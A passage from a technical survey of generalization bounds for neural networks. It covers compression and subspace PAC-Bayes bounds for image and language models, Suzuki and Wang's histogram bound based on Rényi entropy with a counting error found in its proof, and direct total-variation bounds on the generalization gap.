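They also tested whether networks that overfit are harder to compress. On CIFAR-10, they trained the same architecture with different shares of random labels and then removed more and more weights. All the networks could lose half their weights with almost no effect on training accuracy. Beyond that point, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels.

### Trained subspaces, 2022

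Removing weights after training still leaves a list of positions and values that tends to be longer for larger networks. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, avoided this by restricting training itself. They set the N weights of a network to

w = w₀ + A·v

where w₀ is the random initialization, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a short list of k numbers. Training changes only v. A program can regenerate w₀ and A from a random seed that does not depend on the data, so the description has to contain only v. If each entry takes b bits, the complexity term is about bk·ln 2 instead of bN·ln 2.

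Lotfi and colleagues rounded the entries of v to a few learned values during training and encoded frequent values with fewer bits. They also tried different values of k, which adds only a few bits to the description. Harder problems needed a larger k. For MNIST, the best description was 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits for 60,000 images.

| Data set | Zhou and colleagues' method | Lotfi and colleagues, prior without training data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior from part of the training data |
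|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column are much better, but Lotfi and colleagues warn against using them to explain generalization. In these experiments, the network learned almost entirely from the part of the data used to form the prior, and the remaining KL divergence was close to zero. The bound is then little more than Hoeffding's inequality on a validation set. Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight for large networks, while the figure for a prior that uses no training data is 58.2%.

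Lotfi and colleagues also compared two networks with 500,000 weights each, a convolutional network, which processes all regions of an image in the same way, and a fully connected one. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had a shorter description and a better bound. Its advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pixels of the images. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%. The architecture and the structure of the data can therefore change the complexity term a great deal even when the number of weights is fixed.

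### Language models, 2024 and 2025

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) extended the subspace method to language models. It combined the method with low-rank adaptation, which changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. The resulting bounds used smoothed predictions and treated documents as the independent examples, and were the first nonvacuous bounds for large language models.

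Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds in these experiments, whereas the formula bN·ln 2 predicts worse bounds for larger models when the amount of data is fixed. The formula applies only to a code that uses a fixed number of bits for each weight, which the subspace code does not. A larger model can reach the same training loss with fewer trained numbers, or a lower loss with the same number.

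Finzi and colleagues point out, however, that the method required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged their performance. In 2024, a second paper by Lotfi's group counted tokens instead of documents, which spread the same description length over many more examples. Its correction was roughly ln V·√(C/2), or 2.85 nats for the C of 0.139 above. Finzi and colleagues' bound replaces this with C·ln V and the smaller terms.

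Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used training checkpoints at which each model had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding failed on it. The bound improved with size, but only because its smaller terms shrank. According to their fitted curve, τ falls from 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.39 at a billion, which lowers τ·√C from 0.28 to 0.14 nats. The quantization gap also shrinks. The terms C·ln V and √(2C), which total about 2 nats, stay the same.

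Those terms can improve only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues offer two arguments that they do. The first is about the curvature of the loss, which determines how much rounding the weights raises the loss. If the loss is flat in most directions, the number of bits required per weight falls as the network grows. Their measurements on a small Pythia model support this, but the rounding scheme in the argument takes too much compute to run on real models.

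The second argument estimates how much information a model has absorbed during training. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the current model to encode each token, and both then train on it in the same way. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The transmission costs the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model itself:

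information in the model ≈ Σ (loss on token k during training − final model's loss on token k)

This sum does not include the number of weights, N. On the Pythia models, it grew roughly with the square root of N, more slowly than bN. At a billion weights, the fitted curve gives 19 billion bits, compared with 4 billion for 4-bit weights. The two curves cross at around 20 billion weights, beyond the range of the tested models. The estimate is also not a guarantee, because the subtracted cost is not strictly the shortest description of the text given the model. Requential coding, a later method, also describes a model through the data that trained it.

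### Many weight settings, one function

Large networks can have short descriptions partly because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the network's predictions. The risk depends only on the function that the network computes, so the PAC-Bayes theorem also holds if P and Q are distributions over functions. A distribution over weights gives each function the total probability of the weight settings that compute it.

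This change can only lower the complexity term. The KL divergence over weights splits into two parts:

KL over weights = KL over functions + E_Q[ KL( Q(w|f) ‖ P(w|f) ) ]

Here Q(w|f) and P(w|f) are the distributions of the weights given that the network computes the function f. The second part measures how differently Q and P spread over weight settings that compute the same function. It cannot be negative, so the KL over functions is never larger than the KL over weights. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any map applied to both distributions. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2026) applies the same decomposition to a map that averages a predictor over a symmetry, such as shifting an image sideways. This averaging may shrink the complexity term and never increases it.

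The KL over weights can grow with model size even when the KL over functions stays the same. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single number, which is the sum of d weights divided by √d. The prior gives each weight a standard normal distribution, so the number also has a standard normal distribution, whatever d is. The posterior gives each weight a mean of 1/√d and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the number has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL over weights is about 1.81d + 0.5 nats, or 1,808 nats for 1,000 weights, while the KL over functions is 2.3 nats for every d.

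The extra 1,806 nats come from the posterior rather than the prior, because the posterior specifies all 1,000 weights precisely although only their sum affects the function. A posterior that restricts the sum and otherwise leaves the weights as random as they are under the prior would produce the same functions with a KL divergence over weights of 2.3 nats. More generally, for every posterior over functions there is a posterior over weights with the same divergence. The best possible bound from a prior over weights therefore depends only on the prior over functions that it induces.

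Nobody knows how to compute this for a real network. Dziugaite and Roy considered accounting for at least the known symmetries, and they show that if the prior is symmetric, a finite set of m symmetries lowers the divergence by at most ln m. A hidden layer of 600 units has 600! possible orders, so the reduction is at most about 3,242 nats, or 0.007 nats for each of the network's 471,000 weights. In networks with several wide layers, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, but the logarithm of the number of orders grows only slightly faster than the width. Accounting for the order of units therefore cannot offset a divergence of 1.81 nats per weight. Larger reductions have to come from weight settings that compute the same or nearly the same function for less obvious reasons.

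Dziugaite and Roy instead centred the prior on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. The units already have different roles at initialization, and training is unlikely to swap those roles.

### Can a parameter prior be independent of size?

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, attribute the bound's dependence on model size to the prior over parameters. In their view, the compression bounds of Zhou and Lotfi still depend on the scale of the network, and it is unclear when a network can be compressed efficiently. Some earlier theorems are "model-independent" in the sense that they apply to any model, but the values of their bounds depend on quantities such as the norm of the true parameters, which tend to be large for large models. Suzuki and Wang want a bound whose value is the same for all models.

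Wilson calls it a common misconception that PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds must become looser as a model gains parameters. Large models can have short descriptions. For example, Finzi and colleagues note that an architecture and a random seed completely specify an untrained network, however many weights it has. Wilson claims that larger trained models also tend to be more compressible. One possible reason is that flat regions of the loss take up a growing share of the weight space as parameters are added, and weights in flat regions can be specified less precisely.

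Wilson's polynomial example shows that a prior over parameters can give a bound that doesn't grow with model size. Consider a polynomial of order 150 whose prior gives the coefficient of xʲ a variance of 2^(−j)/2, so that high-order coefficients are probably tiny. If only the first 20 powers are needed to fit the data, the posterior can match the prior on the other 130 coefficients, which adds zero nats to the divergence. For inputs between −1 and 1, these random coefficients change the predictions by only about 0.0007. Raising the order to 1,000 or a million would not increase the divergence. If the prior gave every coefficient the same variance, random high-order coefficients would ruin the predictions, so the posterior would have to specify each of them.

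Suzuki and Wang's explanation is therefore too strong as a claim about all priors over parameters. It does describe the methods that treat each weight separately, including the 4-bit code for Pythia and, to a lesser extent, Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks. The mathematics supports Wilson's view, but the evidence that real networks behave like the polynomial is mixed. The 2024 bounds for language models improved with size. Wilson also cites the 2022 results on images, where Lotfi and colleagues found that their bounds could reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks grow. However, larger models tend to generalize better, and Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters. They suggest that better compression methods might reverse this.

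Even a very short code does not give Suzuki and Wang a bound that is independent of the network. The code's length is known only after someone has trained and compressed a particular network, and a different architecture could need a longer code. Their histogram bound places the prior on the training data instead, so no property of the network appears in the formula.

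## A prior over training sets: the histogram bound

A developer can assign prior probabilities to training sets instead of to weights. The learning algorithm turns each training set into a hypothesis, so a distribution over training sets determines a distribution over hypotheses, whatever the size of the network. Suzuki and Wang base their histogram bound on this.

### From training sets to hypotheses

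Let A be a deterministic learning algorithm, with its architecture, initial weights and settings all fixed, and let A(s) be the hypothesis it returns for the training set s. Let Π be a probability distribution over training sets that does not depend on the actual sample S. Drawing a training set from Π and running A on it produces a random hypothesis, whose distribution is

P(h) = sum of Π(s) over all training sets s with A(s) = h

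This P is a valid prior. The actual sample S is one of the training sets that lead to A(S), so P(A(S)) is at least Π(S), and therefore

ln(1/P(A(S))) ≤ ln(1/Π(S))

Inserting this into the countable hypothesis bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + √( (ln(1/Π(S)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The formula does not include the parameter count, so a network with ten weights gets the same correction as one with ten billion if both are trained on the same sample. The developer does not need to compute P or run the algorithm on any other training set, because the bound uses only the prior probability of the sample.

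The argument works only if examples take a finite or countable number of values, which is true of any data stored on a computer. The weights can still be real numbers, because an algorithm can't produce more different networks than there are training sets.

The developer must also fix the algorithm before seeing the sample. Choosing among K algorithms afterwards adds ln K to the complexity term, as with a mixture of K priors.

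### Why ordered sequences fail

The simplest prior over training sets treats the sample as an ordered sequence of n independent draws. Suppose the developer knew the true probability q(z) of every example z and used it for the prior. The prior probability of the sample would be q(x₁)·q(x₂)·…·q(xₙ). Even with this prior, the average complexity term would be n·H, where H is the Shannon entropy, the average of ln(1/q(z)) for one example.

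No other prior Π over sequences has a lower average value of ln(1/Π(S)), because for any Π this average equals n·H plus the KL divergence of the true sample distribution from Π, which is never negative.

The bound divides the complexity term by 2n, so the sample size cancels and the correction stays near √(H/2) as n grows. If each example is a fair coin flip, H is 0.69 nats and the correction is 0.59. If each example takes one of 1,000 equally likely values, H is 6.9 nats and the correction is 1.86, which makes the bound vacuous.

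### Counting histograms

Most of the information in a long sequence concerns the order of the examples, which many algorithms ignore. An algorithm is symmetric if it returns the same hypothesis for every ordering of the training set. Gradient descent on the full training set is symmetric because each step uses the average gradient over all examples. A rule is also symmetric if it picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error and breaks ties in a fixed way.

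SGD processes examples one after another, so its result usually depends on their order. But a developer can make any algorithm symmetric by sorting the training set first and then shuffling it with a fixed random seed.

A symmetric algorithm uses only the histogram of the training set, which records how often each possible value occurs. Information theorists call this histogram, divided by n, the type of the sequence, and call arguments that count types the method of types.

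If there are m possible values, a histogram consists of m counts that add up to n. The first m − 1 counts determine the last one, and each lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^(m−1) histograms. This number grows polynomially with n, whereas the number of sequences, mⁿ, grows exponentially. For two values and 10,000 examples, there are 2^10,000 sequences but only 10,001 histograms.

A uniform prior over histograms therefore gives every symmetric algorithm the bound

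R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + √( ((m − 1)·ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The complexity term now grows only with the logarithm of n, so the correction goes to zero as the sample grows.

The exact number of histograms is smaller. A histogram corresponds to a row of n examples with m − 1 dividers separating the values, so the number of histograms is the number of ways to choose m − 1 of the n + m − 1 places for the dividers. The table shows the effect for 1,000 possible values and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the sharper form of the countable bound for hypotheses with no training errors.

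| Training examples | Correction, simple count | Correction, exact count | Limit on risk, zero training error, exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.0079 |

When the number of examples equals the number of values an example can take, the simple count gives a vacuous bound, and the exact count gives a bound worse than the error rate of a coin flip. Both bounds are useful when there are a thousand examples per possible value, even for a network with far more weights than examples.

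### Randomized and private algorithms

*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund, 2020) had already applied this count, including to algorithms that use randomness, before Suzuki and Wang's paper. When an algorithm uses randomness, each histogram gives a distribution over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. SGD with random initial weights and random shuffling is one such algorithm, provided the distribution of its results does not depend on the original order of the data.

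Their prior is the equal mixture of these distributions over all histograms. The posterior for the actual sample is one component of the mixture, so the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the number of components. This is the same inequality that limits the cost of hedging between several priors. For a loss in [0, 1], the average gap over samples then satisfies

E[R − R̂] ≤ √( (m − 1)·ln(n + 1) / (2n) )

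This bound is already model-independent in Suzuki and Wang's sense. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that it does not depend on how the algorithm works and holds even if the algorithm selects a different hypothesis for every data set. They also point out that their limit on the KL divergence can be used in a PAC-Bayes bound to give a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The work focused mainly on differentially private algorithms, whose output distributions change little when one training example changes. If two training sets differ in k examples, the KL divergence between their output distributions is at most kε, where ε is the privacy parameter. One can therefore divide the histograms into cells and include only one representative from each in the prior, rather than a separate component for every histogram.

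Suppose one cuts the range of each of the first m − 1 counts into t equal parts. There are then at most t^(m−1) cells, and every histogram is within (m − 1)·n/t changed examples of a representative. The KL divergence from the mixture is at most

(m − 1)·εn/t + (m − 1)·ln t

The first term comes from the distance to the representative, and the second comes from spreading the prior over the representatives. The sum is smallest at t = εn, where it equals (m − 1)·(1 + ln(εn)). This choice is possible if ε lies between 1/n and 1.

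The gain from privacy is modest in the earlier example with 1,000 values and a million examples. At ε = 0.2, a version of the bound that counts the cells more carefully limits the average gap to 0.060, compared with 0.063 for an algorithm without privacy. An older bound for private algorithms gives ε/2, or 0.1, at every sample size, whereas the histogram bound goes to zero as the sample grows. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues emphasize this advantage in their 2024 monograph, since earlier bounds guaranteed a vanishing gap only if ε also went to zero.

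The older bound is tighter when privacy is stricter. At ε = 0.01, it limits the average gap to 0.005, compared with 0.047 for the histogram bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund also recommend the older bounds for small samples and for data with many possible values.

Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026) tightened the results for private algorithms in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*. The 2020 argument compares the posterior with only one component of the mixture, although the others also contribute. Privacy guarantees a minimum for their contribution. If the training sets of two components differ in k examples, the probability that one component gives any set of hypotheses is at least e^(−εk) times the probability that the other gives the same set.

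In Liu and colleagues' simplest theorem, this subtracts ln(1 + e^(−εn)), which is at most 0.69 nats, from the complexity term. They also optimize the number of cells and use a sharper formula for the number of histograms. The formula is nearly exact for 1,000 values and a million examples. With ten million examples and a million possible values, their bounds improved substantially on the 2020 bounds only for small ε. They also bound the maximal leakage, another measure of how much the hypothesis reveals about the sample, which leads to guarantees that hold with high probability instead of on average.

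### The true distribution as a prior

A uniform prior gives the same probability to every histogram, including one in which all million examples are identical. It also requires a finite number of possible values. Suzuki and Wang replace it with the actual distribution of the histogram when the examples are independent draws from D. This is the multinomial distribution. If n_z is the number of times the value z occurs, a histogram T has the probability

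P(T) = [ n! / (product of all n_z!) ] · [ product of all q(z)^(n_z) ]

The first factor is the number of sequences with this histogram, and the second is the probability of each sequence. Using this prior instead of the prior over sequences reduces the complexity term by the logarithm of the number of orderings.

For 1,000 equally likely values and a million examples, the sequence has an entropy of about 6.9 million nats. Only about 4,864 of these come from the histogram, and the rest come from the order of the examples. For a typical sample, the correction is 0.049, compared with 0.063 for the uniform prior over histograms.

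Among priors over histograms, the multinomial prior has the smallest complexity term on average over samples. As with sequences, this is because the average under any other prior equals the entropy of the histogram plus a KL divergence. Like other priors that depend on D, the multinomial prior gives a valid bound that a developer cannot compute.

### Rényi entropy

The entropy of the histogram depends on the sample size as well as the distribution. To separate the two, Suzuki and Wang use the Rényi entropy, which for an order α other than 1 is

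H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · ln( sum of q(z)^α over all values z )

As α approaches 1, H_α becomes the Shannon entropy. At α = 0, it is the logarithm of the number of values with positive probability. For α between 0 and 1, it gives rare values more weight than the Shannon entropy does, but still less than common values. If m values are equally likely, H_α is ln m at every order, so exp(H_α) can serve as an effective number of values when the distribution is not uniform.

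Rare values matter because each one that occurs adds to the complexity of the histogram. Consider two distributions:

- 2,000 values are equally likely.
- One value has probability 1/2, and a million others share the remaining probability equally.

Both distributions have a Shannon entropy of 7.6 nats. With 20,000 examples, the correction under the multinomial prior is about 0.36 for the uniform distribution and 1.18 for the second. The second correction is larger because about 10,000 of the draws fall on rare values, nearly all of them different, and the histogram has to record which ones occurred. The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 reflects this difference. It is 7.6 nats for the uniform distribution and 13.1 nats for the second, which correspond to 2,000 and about 501,000 effective values.

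A short calculation for α = 1/2 shows how the Rényi entropy enters the bound. The entropy of the histogram is at most the sum of the entropies of the separate counts. The count for the value z has the mean λ = n·q(z). Among all distributions on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with mean λ, the geometric distribution has the largest entropy, which is

(1 + λ)·ln(1 + λ) − λ·ln λ

This is at most 2·ln 2·√λ for every λ, with equality at λ = 1. Let M = exp(H_½), the effective number of values at order 1/2. The sum of √q(z) over all values is √M, so adding up the limits for the separate counts gives

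entropy of the histogram ≤ 2·ln 2·√(nM)

For a symmetric, deterministic algorithm, the mutual information between the hypothesis and the sample cannot exceed this entropy. The average gap is therefore at most

√( (entropy of the histogram) / (2n) ) ≤ 0.83·(M/n)^(1/4)

The gap is thus guaranteed to be small on average once the number of examples is much larger than the effective number of values.

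A guarantee with high probability also needs a limit on the complexity term of the individual sample. One can get it by applying Markov's inequality to 1/√P(T), whose average is the sum of √P(T) over all histograms. That sum is at most √e·n^(1/4)·exp(√(nM)). Using half of δ for this step and half for the countable bound, one finds that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + √( (2√(nM) + ½·ln n + 1 + 3·ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

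Only the sample size, the confidence parameter δ and the effective number of values M appear in the correction.

Other orders give different trade-offs. For any α between 0 and 1, the entropy of the histogram is at most a constant times n^α·exp((1 − α)·H_α), where the constant depends only on α. The limit on the average gap is then proportional to

(exp(H_α)/n)^((1−α)/2)

A lower order makes the bound shrink faster as n grows, but it raises the Rényi entropy and, for α near 0, the constant. The best order depends on the distribution and the sample size. Suzuki and Wang conclude that the gap can stay small for arbitrarily large models if there is enough data relative to the Rényi entropy.

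### Three kinds of distribution

Suzuki and Wang apply their result to finite distributions and to infinite ones whose probabilities fall exponentially or as a power law. The resulting rates differ because the histogram's entropy depends mainly on how many different values the sample is likely to contain. A value with a large expected count adds roughly half the logarithm of that count to the entropy, and a value unlikely to occur adds very little.

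- **Finite distributions.** With m possible values, nearly all of them eventually occur many times. The entropy grows like (m − 1)/2 · ln n, and the correction shrinks like √(ln n/n).
- **Exponential decay.** If the kth value has probability 2^(−k), a sample of n examples contains about log₂ n different values. The entropy grows like (ln n)², and the correction shrinks like ln n/√n.
- **Power laws.** If the probability of the kth value is proportional to k^(−γ), with γ > 1, the number of different values in the sample grows like n^(1/γ). The entropy grows at the same rate, and the correction shrinks like n^(−(1−1/γ)/2).

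The table gives the typical correction for one distribution of each kind, with a million examples, the multinomial prior and δ = 0.05.

| Distribution | Possible values | Entropy of the histogram | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1,000 | 4,864 nats | 0.049 |
| Proportional to 2^(−k) | infinite | about 88 nats | 0.007 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | infinite | about 4,300 nats | 0.046 |

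The exponential distribution has infinitely many possible values, but its correction is much smaller than that of the uniform distribution over 1,000 values, because a million examples drawn from it usually contain only about 20 different values. The count (n + 1)^(m−1) would give an infinite complexity term for the exponential distribution.

At this sample size, the correction for the power law is nearly the same as for the uniform distribution, but it shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows. For γ = 2, it shrinks like n^(−1/4), so dividing it by ten takes 10,000 times as many examples, compared with about 150 times as many for the uniform distribution.

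For a power law, the Rényi entropy of order α is finite only if α is greater than 1/γ, because otherwise the sum of q(z)^α diverges. For γ = 2, this rules out the order 1/2, for which the sum is a multiple of the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Orders slightly above 1/2 keep the entropy finite and give a rate slightly slower than n^(−1/4). A distribution with a heavier tail needs an order closer to 1, at which the bound shrinks more slowly.

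Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the entropy cannot be measured in practice. It depends on the probabilities of rare values, many of which never occur in the sample.

### Random labels

Suzuki and Wang use their bound to explain a well-known experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and trained standard networks on the relabeled data. The networks still reached zero training error with the learning rate schedule unchanged. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the training error was also zero, and the test error rose with that fraction, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

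Any bound that depends only on the network and its training procedure has to allow for a gap of 90 percentage points with both true and random labels, because the experiment used the same network and procedure for both. The histogram bound depends on the data distribution, which the random labels changed.

Suppose that each image has exactly one correct label. An example then consists of an image x with probability q(x) and the label that belongs to it, so the labelled examples have the same Rényi entropy as the images alone. If each image instead gets one of K labels at random, its probability is divided equally among K possible examples. The sum in the definition of the Rényi entropy becomes

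K · Σ (q(x)/K)^α = K^(1−α) · Σ q(x)^α

Taking the logarithm and dividing by 1 − α shows that random labels add exactly ln K to the entropy at every order. For ten classes, this is 2.3 nats, which makes the effective number of values ten times as large. The developer therefore needs about ten times as many examples for the same limit on the gap.

The calculation also covers partly random labels. At order 1/2, replacing 20% of the labels with random ones adds 1.56 nats, which raises the required number of examples by a factor of about 4.7. Replacing half of them adds 2.03 nats, which raises it by a factor of about 7.6. The bound thus gets worse as the share of random labels grows, as did the test errors that Zhang and colleagues measured.

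A higher entropy permits a larger gap but does not cause one. A classifier that gives every image the same label has almost no gap on random labels, even though it has the same bound as the networks in the experiment. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a more direct reason for the 90% figure. Random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so a classifier trained on them should get no more than 1/K of the test labels right. If its training error is zero, the gap must be at least 1 − 1/K.

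The entropy helps determine how large a sample a network can fit with zero training error. If the sample were much larger than the effective number of labelled images, most images would occur many times with different random labels. A classifier that gives each image a single label could not fit them all, so its training error would rise towards 90%. The test error would stay at 90%, so the gap between the two would close.

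## What the histogram bound establishes

The proof of Suzuki and Wang's theorem contains a counting error, but a more direct argument gives a stronger bound under weaker conditions. That argument also shows that the guarantee depends on the sample being so large that most new examples repeat old ones, which makes the gap small.

### A counting error in the proof

Suzuki and Wang need to limit how far the empirical distribution, which gives each value z the probability n_z/n, can be from the true distribution D. They measure this with the KL divergence, because it makes up most of the histogram's complexity term. Let T̂ be the empirical distribution and k the number of occupied values, meaning those that occur at least once. Under the multinomial prior, the method of types gives

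n·KL(T̂‖D) ≤ ln(1/P(T)) ≤ n·KL(T̂‖D) + (k − 1)·ln(n + 1)

By the first inequality, a histogram with divergence ε has a probability of at most exp(−nε). Multiplying this by the number of histograms bounds the probability that the sample has any such histogram. Suzuki and Wang do this in Lemma 30 of their appendix for histograms with k occupied values, and they count about (n − 1)^(k−1) of them. Their count includes the ways to divide n examples among k given values, but not the choice of which k values occur. With 1,000 possible values and 10 occupied ones, there are about 2.6 · 10²³ choices, which would add 54 nats to the logarithm of the count.

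A sample of one example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose D is uniform over M values. The empirical distribution gives the drawn value probability 1, while D gives it 1/M, so the divergence is ln M for every possible sample. The lemma's bound on the probability of this divergence is only about 1/M because it accounts for a single histogram. There are M possible histograms, one for each value, and their probabilities add up to 1.

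Suzuki and Wang posted the paper in May 2025 and revised it that November. A text dated 15 May 2026 gives the same count.

The standard version of the lemma comes from a textbook by Cover and Thomas. As *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers* (2020) quotes it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(T̂‖D) ≤ (m·ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / n

where m is the number of all possible values, occupied or not. This is correct, but it is useless for distributions with infinitely many values. Adding the missing choices to Lemma 30 causes the same problem, since there are infinitely many ways to choose even one occupied value. A union bound over histograms therefore cannot repair the lemma. The bound derived earlier from Markov's inequality, with the effective number of values M at order 1/2, does not use the lemma and remains valid.

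### A direct bound

The following argument differs from Suzuki and Wang's and needs no histograms, priors or code lengths. It uses the total variation distance between the true probabilities q(z) and the empirical ones q̂(z):

TV = ½ · Σ |q(z) − q̂(z)|

**From the gap to the distance.** The risk of a hypothesis h is the sum of q(z)·ℓ(h, z) over all values z, and the empirical risk is the same sum with q̂(z). For a loss in [0, 1],

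R(h) − R̂(h) = Σ (q(z) − q̂(z))·ℓ(h, z) ≤ TV

The sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever q(z) exceeds q̂(z) and 0 elsewhere, in which case it equals the total of the positive differences. Because q and q̂ both sum to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, so each is half of the total absolute difference. For a loss in an interval of width Δ, the sum is at most Δ·TV.

This inequality holds with certainty, for every sample and every hypothesis. What remains is to limit TV, which involves only the data.

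**The mean distance.** Let K be the expected number of different values in the sample. TV also equals the sum of the positive parts of q̂(z) − q(z), and only values that occur in the sample contribute to it. The variance of q̂(z) is at most q(z)/n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean contribution of z is at most

√( P(z occurs) · q(z)/n )

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again to the sum over z gives

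E[TV] ≤ √( Σ P(z occurs) ) · √( Σ q(z)/n ) = √(K/n)

**Deviations from the mean.** Replacing one training example changes TV by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent examples that no single example can change much. Here it limits the deviation from the mean to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis therefore satisfies

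R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(K/n) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) )

The bound does not require the learning algorithm to be symmetric, so it covers SGD and Adam, which Suzuki and Wang exclude. The developer can also choose among any number of algorithms after seeing the sample without loosening the bound. The bound would hold even for a hypothesis chosen by someone who knew D and wanted the gap to be as large as possible.

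The distance has a limit in terms of the Rényi entropy too. Each value contributes at most q(z) to the mean distance, and also at most √(q(z)/n). For any order α from 1/2 up to 1, the smaller of these two numbers is at most q(z)^α · n^(−(1−α)). Summing over all values gives

E[TV] ≤ (exp(H_α)/n)^(1−α)

Up to a constant, this is the square of the rate that the histogram's entropy gives. At order 1/2, for example, the limit falls like n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/4). Lower orders cannot improve on order 1/2, because the Rényi entropy never decreases as the order falls. Suzuki and Wang are therefore right that enough data relative to the Rényi entropy keeps the gap small for models of any size, although their proof contains an error.

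The table compares the bounds for 1,000 equally likely values, a million examples and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Correction | Covers SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Wang's theorem | 0.25 | no |
| Uniform prior over histograms, simple count | 0.083 | no |
| Multinomial prior over histograms | 0.049 | no |
| Direct bound | 0.033 | yes |

The 0.25 divides δ equally among the three events that the theorem has to rule out. The part of the theorem's correction that allows for random deviations from the mean shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/4), even when the number of values is finite. When n is large, reducing the correction to a tenth of its size therefore takes about 10,000 times as many examples, compared with 100 times for the direct bound.

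The second row also holds without a symmetric algorithm. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL(T̂‖D)/2). Substituting Cover and Thomas's bound on the divergence gives a correction of 0.083 for every hypothesis, whatever algorithm produced it.

### Earlier results on learning a distribution

Statisticians have long studied how quickly an empirical distribution approaches the true one, often without learning algorithms in mind. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) measures this with total variation distance because it determines how well sample averages match true averages for all functions with values in [0, 1] at once. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, use the same fact, writing the distance as the largest gap between true and sample averages over all functions with values 0 or 1. If each of these functions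 marks where a classifier errs, the distance is the gap between true and sample error rates for the worst possible pattern of errors.

If the number of possible values m is known and finite, the mean distance is at most ½·√(m/n), which halves the main term. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves this with the Cauchy–Schwarz and McDiarmid inequalities, though its purpose is to compare rewritten texts. In the example with 1,000 values, the correction falls from 0.033 to 0.017.

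For distributions with infinitely many values, Cohen and colleagues cite a sharper limit by Berend and Kontorovich:

E[TV] ≤ Σ q(z) over values with q(z) < 1/n, plus (1/(2√n)) · Σ √q(z) over the others

The first sum is the total probability of the values whose expected count in a sample of n examples is less than one. The next table shows this limit for the three distributions from the discussion of the multinomial prior, again with a million examples and δ = 0.05.

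| Distribution | Multinomial prior over histograms | Direct bound with K | Berend and Kontorovich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely values | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Proportional to 2^(−k) | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.005 |

The difference is largest for the power law. A million examples contain about 1,400 different values on average, but most of these are rare and have little total probability. The histogram must still record which of them occurred, which takes several nats per value, although they hardly affect the risk.

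All these limits depend on the unknown distribution, as the Rényi entropy does. Cohen and colleagues give one that a developer can compute. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TV ≤ (1/√n) · Σ √q̂(z) + 3·√( ln(2/δ)/(2n) )

The first term equals √(M̂/n), where M̂ is the effective number of values at order 1/2, calculated from the sample instead of from D. For 1,000 equally likely values and a million examples, the right-hand side is about 0.036, barely more than the direct bound. Calculating M̂ from the sample largely overcomes the problem that nobody can measure the entropy in Suzuki and Wang's bound. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other method of estimating D can improve on a guarantee of this kind by more than a constant factor.

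They show, however, that the distance can shrink arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, there is a distribution for which twice the mean distance stays above that sequence at every sample size. A developer who knows nothing about D therefore cannot determine in advance how many samples are enough.

### Missing mass

For a hypothesis with no training errors, an even simpler argument works. An example includes its label, so a hypothesis with zero loss on the sample has zero loss on every value that occurs in it. The hypothesis can be wrong only on values that do not occur. The total probability of these values is known as the missing mass, and it limits the risk:

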